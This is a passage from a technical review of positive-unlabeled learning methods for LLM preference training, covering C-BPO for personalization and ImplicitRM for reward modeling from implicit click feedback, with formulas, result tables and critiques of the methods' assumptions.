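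A second reason for the difference, according to Kobayashi and colleagues, is that PU-DPO is given the class prior and Dr-DPO is not. In their controlled experiment, PU-DPO was given the exact prior, so the comparison favors it more than a practical application would.

### Other people's writing as unlabeled data

Ma and colleagues use the PU risk to adapt a model to one person's writing. That person's past texts are the positives, and texts by other people act as negatives. But the other people's texts also contain much that the person would write, such as correct grammar and the conventions of a news headline. Treating these texts as purely bad teaches the model to avoid the shared features.

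Their method, C-BPO, puts BCO's classifier loss into the PU risk:

$$R_p(+) + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\big(0,\; R_u(-) - \alpha\,R_p(-)\big)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ replaces $t$. Positives and negatives have equal total weight here, so if the mixture assumption held, the log-odds would estimate $\log w$ without a class-prior term.

The assumption doesn't hold literally, because none of the other people's texts are by the target user. Ma and colleagues argue that it holds for features that users share, and reinterpret $\alpha$ as the degree of overlap. The analogy is reasonable, but it loses the guarantee. If a text is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely to come from the target user as from the pool, subtracting $\alpha\,p^+$ from the pool leaves a negative density, and the unclipped loss has no finite minimum for that text. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this happens when a text is more than twice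 as likely to come from the user as from the pool, as most of the user's own texts probably are.

The method may also succeed for another reason. With the same value of $\alpha$, the loss on the user's own texts before clipping is $-z$, so training pushes their log-probability up with constant strength, as in ordinary fine-tuning, whereas BCO's push weakens as the model learns a text.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers train a classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's, then divide its average output on other people's texts by its average output on held-out texts by the user. This follows an older method by Elkan and Noto. Du Plessis and colleagues show that the older method is a form of the unpenalized matching that overestimates $t$. In the three-response example, with equal numbers of clicked answers and pool answers, the method would return 0.81 instead of 0.5.

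C-BPO was tested with Mistral 7B on five writing tasks. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated text shares with what the user wrote. CoPE is a DPO-based method for personalization.

| | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
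| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than plain fine-tuning on every task, so treating other people's texts as rejected was worse than not using them. With the correction, the same texts helped, and C-BPO had the best score on nine of ten measures. The exception was ROUGE-L for Reddit posts, where C-BPO scored 0.118 and CoPE scored 0.120.

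Another experiment supports the overlap interpretation more directly. The researchers chose the other texts to be either as similar to the user's as possible or as different as possible. The best $\alpha$ was higher for similar texts and lower for different ones, as expected if $\alpha$ measures shared features. Among similar users, BCO greatly lowered the token probabilities of the other users' texts, and C-BPO largely avoided this.

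### When the chance of a click varies

The SCAR assumption, that every good output is equally likely to be marked as good, fits clicks poorly. Users who like a code answer will probably copy it, but users who like advice will probably just read it. If users like 80% of both, and copy half of the code they like but only 5% of the advice they like, the copy rates are 40% and 4%. A model trained to treat copying as approval and not copying as rejection would learn that advice is bad.

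Pairwise comparisons remove this bias only if the chance of a click depends on the prompt alone. When two good answers to one prompt differ in format, training favors the one that is easier to copy.

Bekker and Davis replace SCAR with a weaker assumption, selection at random, under which the chance of a label, which they call the propensity score, depends on the attributes of the case. If the propensity score is known, dividing the click rate by it gives the approval rate, just as dividing by $c$ does under SCAR. Otherwise the problem has no unique solution, because a low click rate could mean that an answer is bad or that people seldom click on answers of its kind. They therefore assume that the propensity score depends only on a few known attributes, such as the type of question, so that SCAR holds within each group of cases with the same attributes. PU-DPO uses the same idea when it sets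 a separate class prior for each subtype.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate the propensity from the clicks themselves. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One predicts whether the user likes a response, and the other whether the user would act on it. A click requires both, so

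$$P(\text{click}\mid x,y) = P(\text{like}\mid x,y)\times P(\text{act}\mid x,y)$$

For each response without a click, the current predictions give the probabilities of three explanations: the user liked it but didn't act, would have acted but didn't like it, or neither liked it nor would have acted. Training uses these probabilities as soft labels for both networks, then recomputes them. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the probabilities are correct.

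That condition assumes that the hard part, separating the two probabilities, is already done. A click rate of 0.2 could be $0.5 \times 0.4$ or $0.25 \times 0.8$, and there is no way to tell which from the clicks alone. Swapping the two networks' predictions would leave the likelihood of every click unchanged, so the data don't identify which network predicts approval. Unlike Bekker and Davis, Wang and colleagues give both networks the same inputs, so the difference between the networks has to come from initialization and other details of training.

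The tests used three datasets whose known ratings were converted into simulated clicks. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained. The "best alternative" is the strongest of 14 other methods on each dataset.

| $R^2$ | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing clicks treated as rejections | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
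| Non-negative PU risk | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| Best alternative | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM, propensity network frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Another method, SelectMix, had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The advantage over treating missing clicks as rejections was largest when clicks were rare. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 in $R^2$ when a tenth of the good responses got a click and 0.10 when nine tenths did.

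These results are strong evidence against treating missing clicks as rejections, but they hardly test the handling of selection bias. In the simulation, the chance of an action depends only on whether the response is good, and the program then hides or reveals good responses at random to reach the desired click rate. Every good response therefore has the same chance of a click, so the data are selected completely at random (SCAR). Performance drops with a frozen propensity network, more likely because the network uses a wrong but roughly constant click rate than because propensities vary, as Wang and colleagues infer.

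The better reward models led to safer policies. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on rewards learned from the simulated clicks on PKU-SafeRLHF, then used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge its answers to harmful requests from HarmBench. The share of answers judged safe was 83.8% when missing clicks were treated as rejections, 90.6% with the best alternative tested and 92.6% with ImplicitRM. Testing for selection bias would require real logs and ratings from a random sample of users who didn't click.
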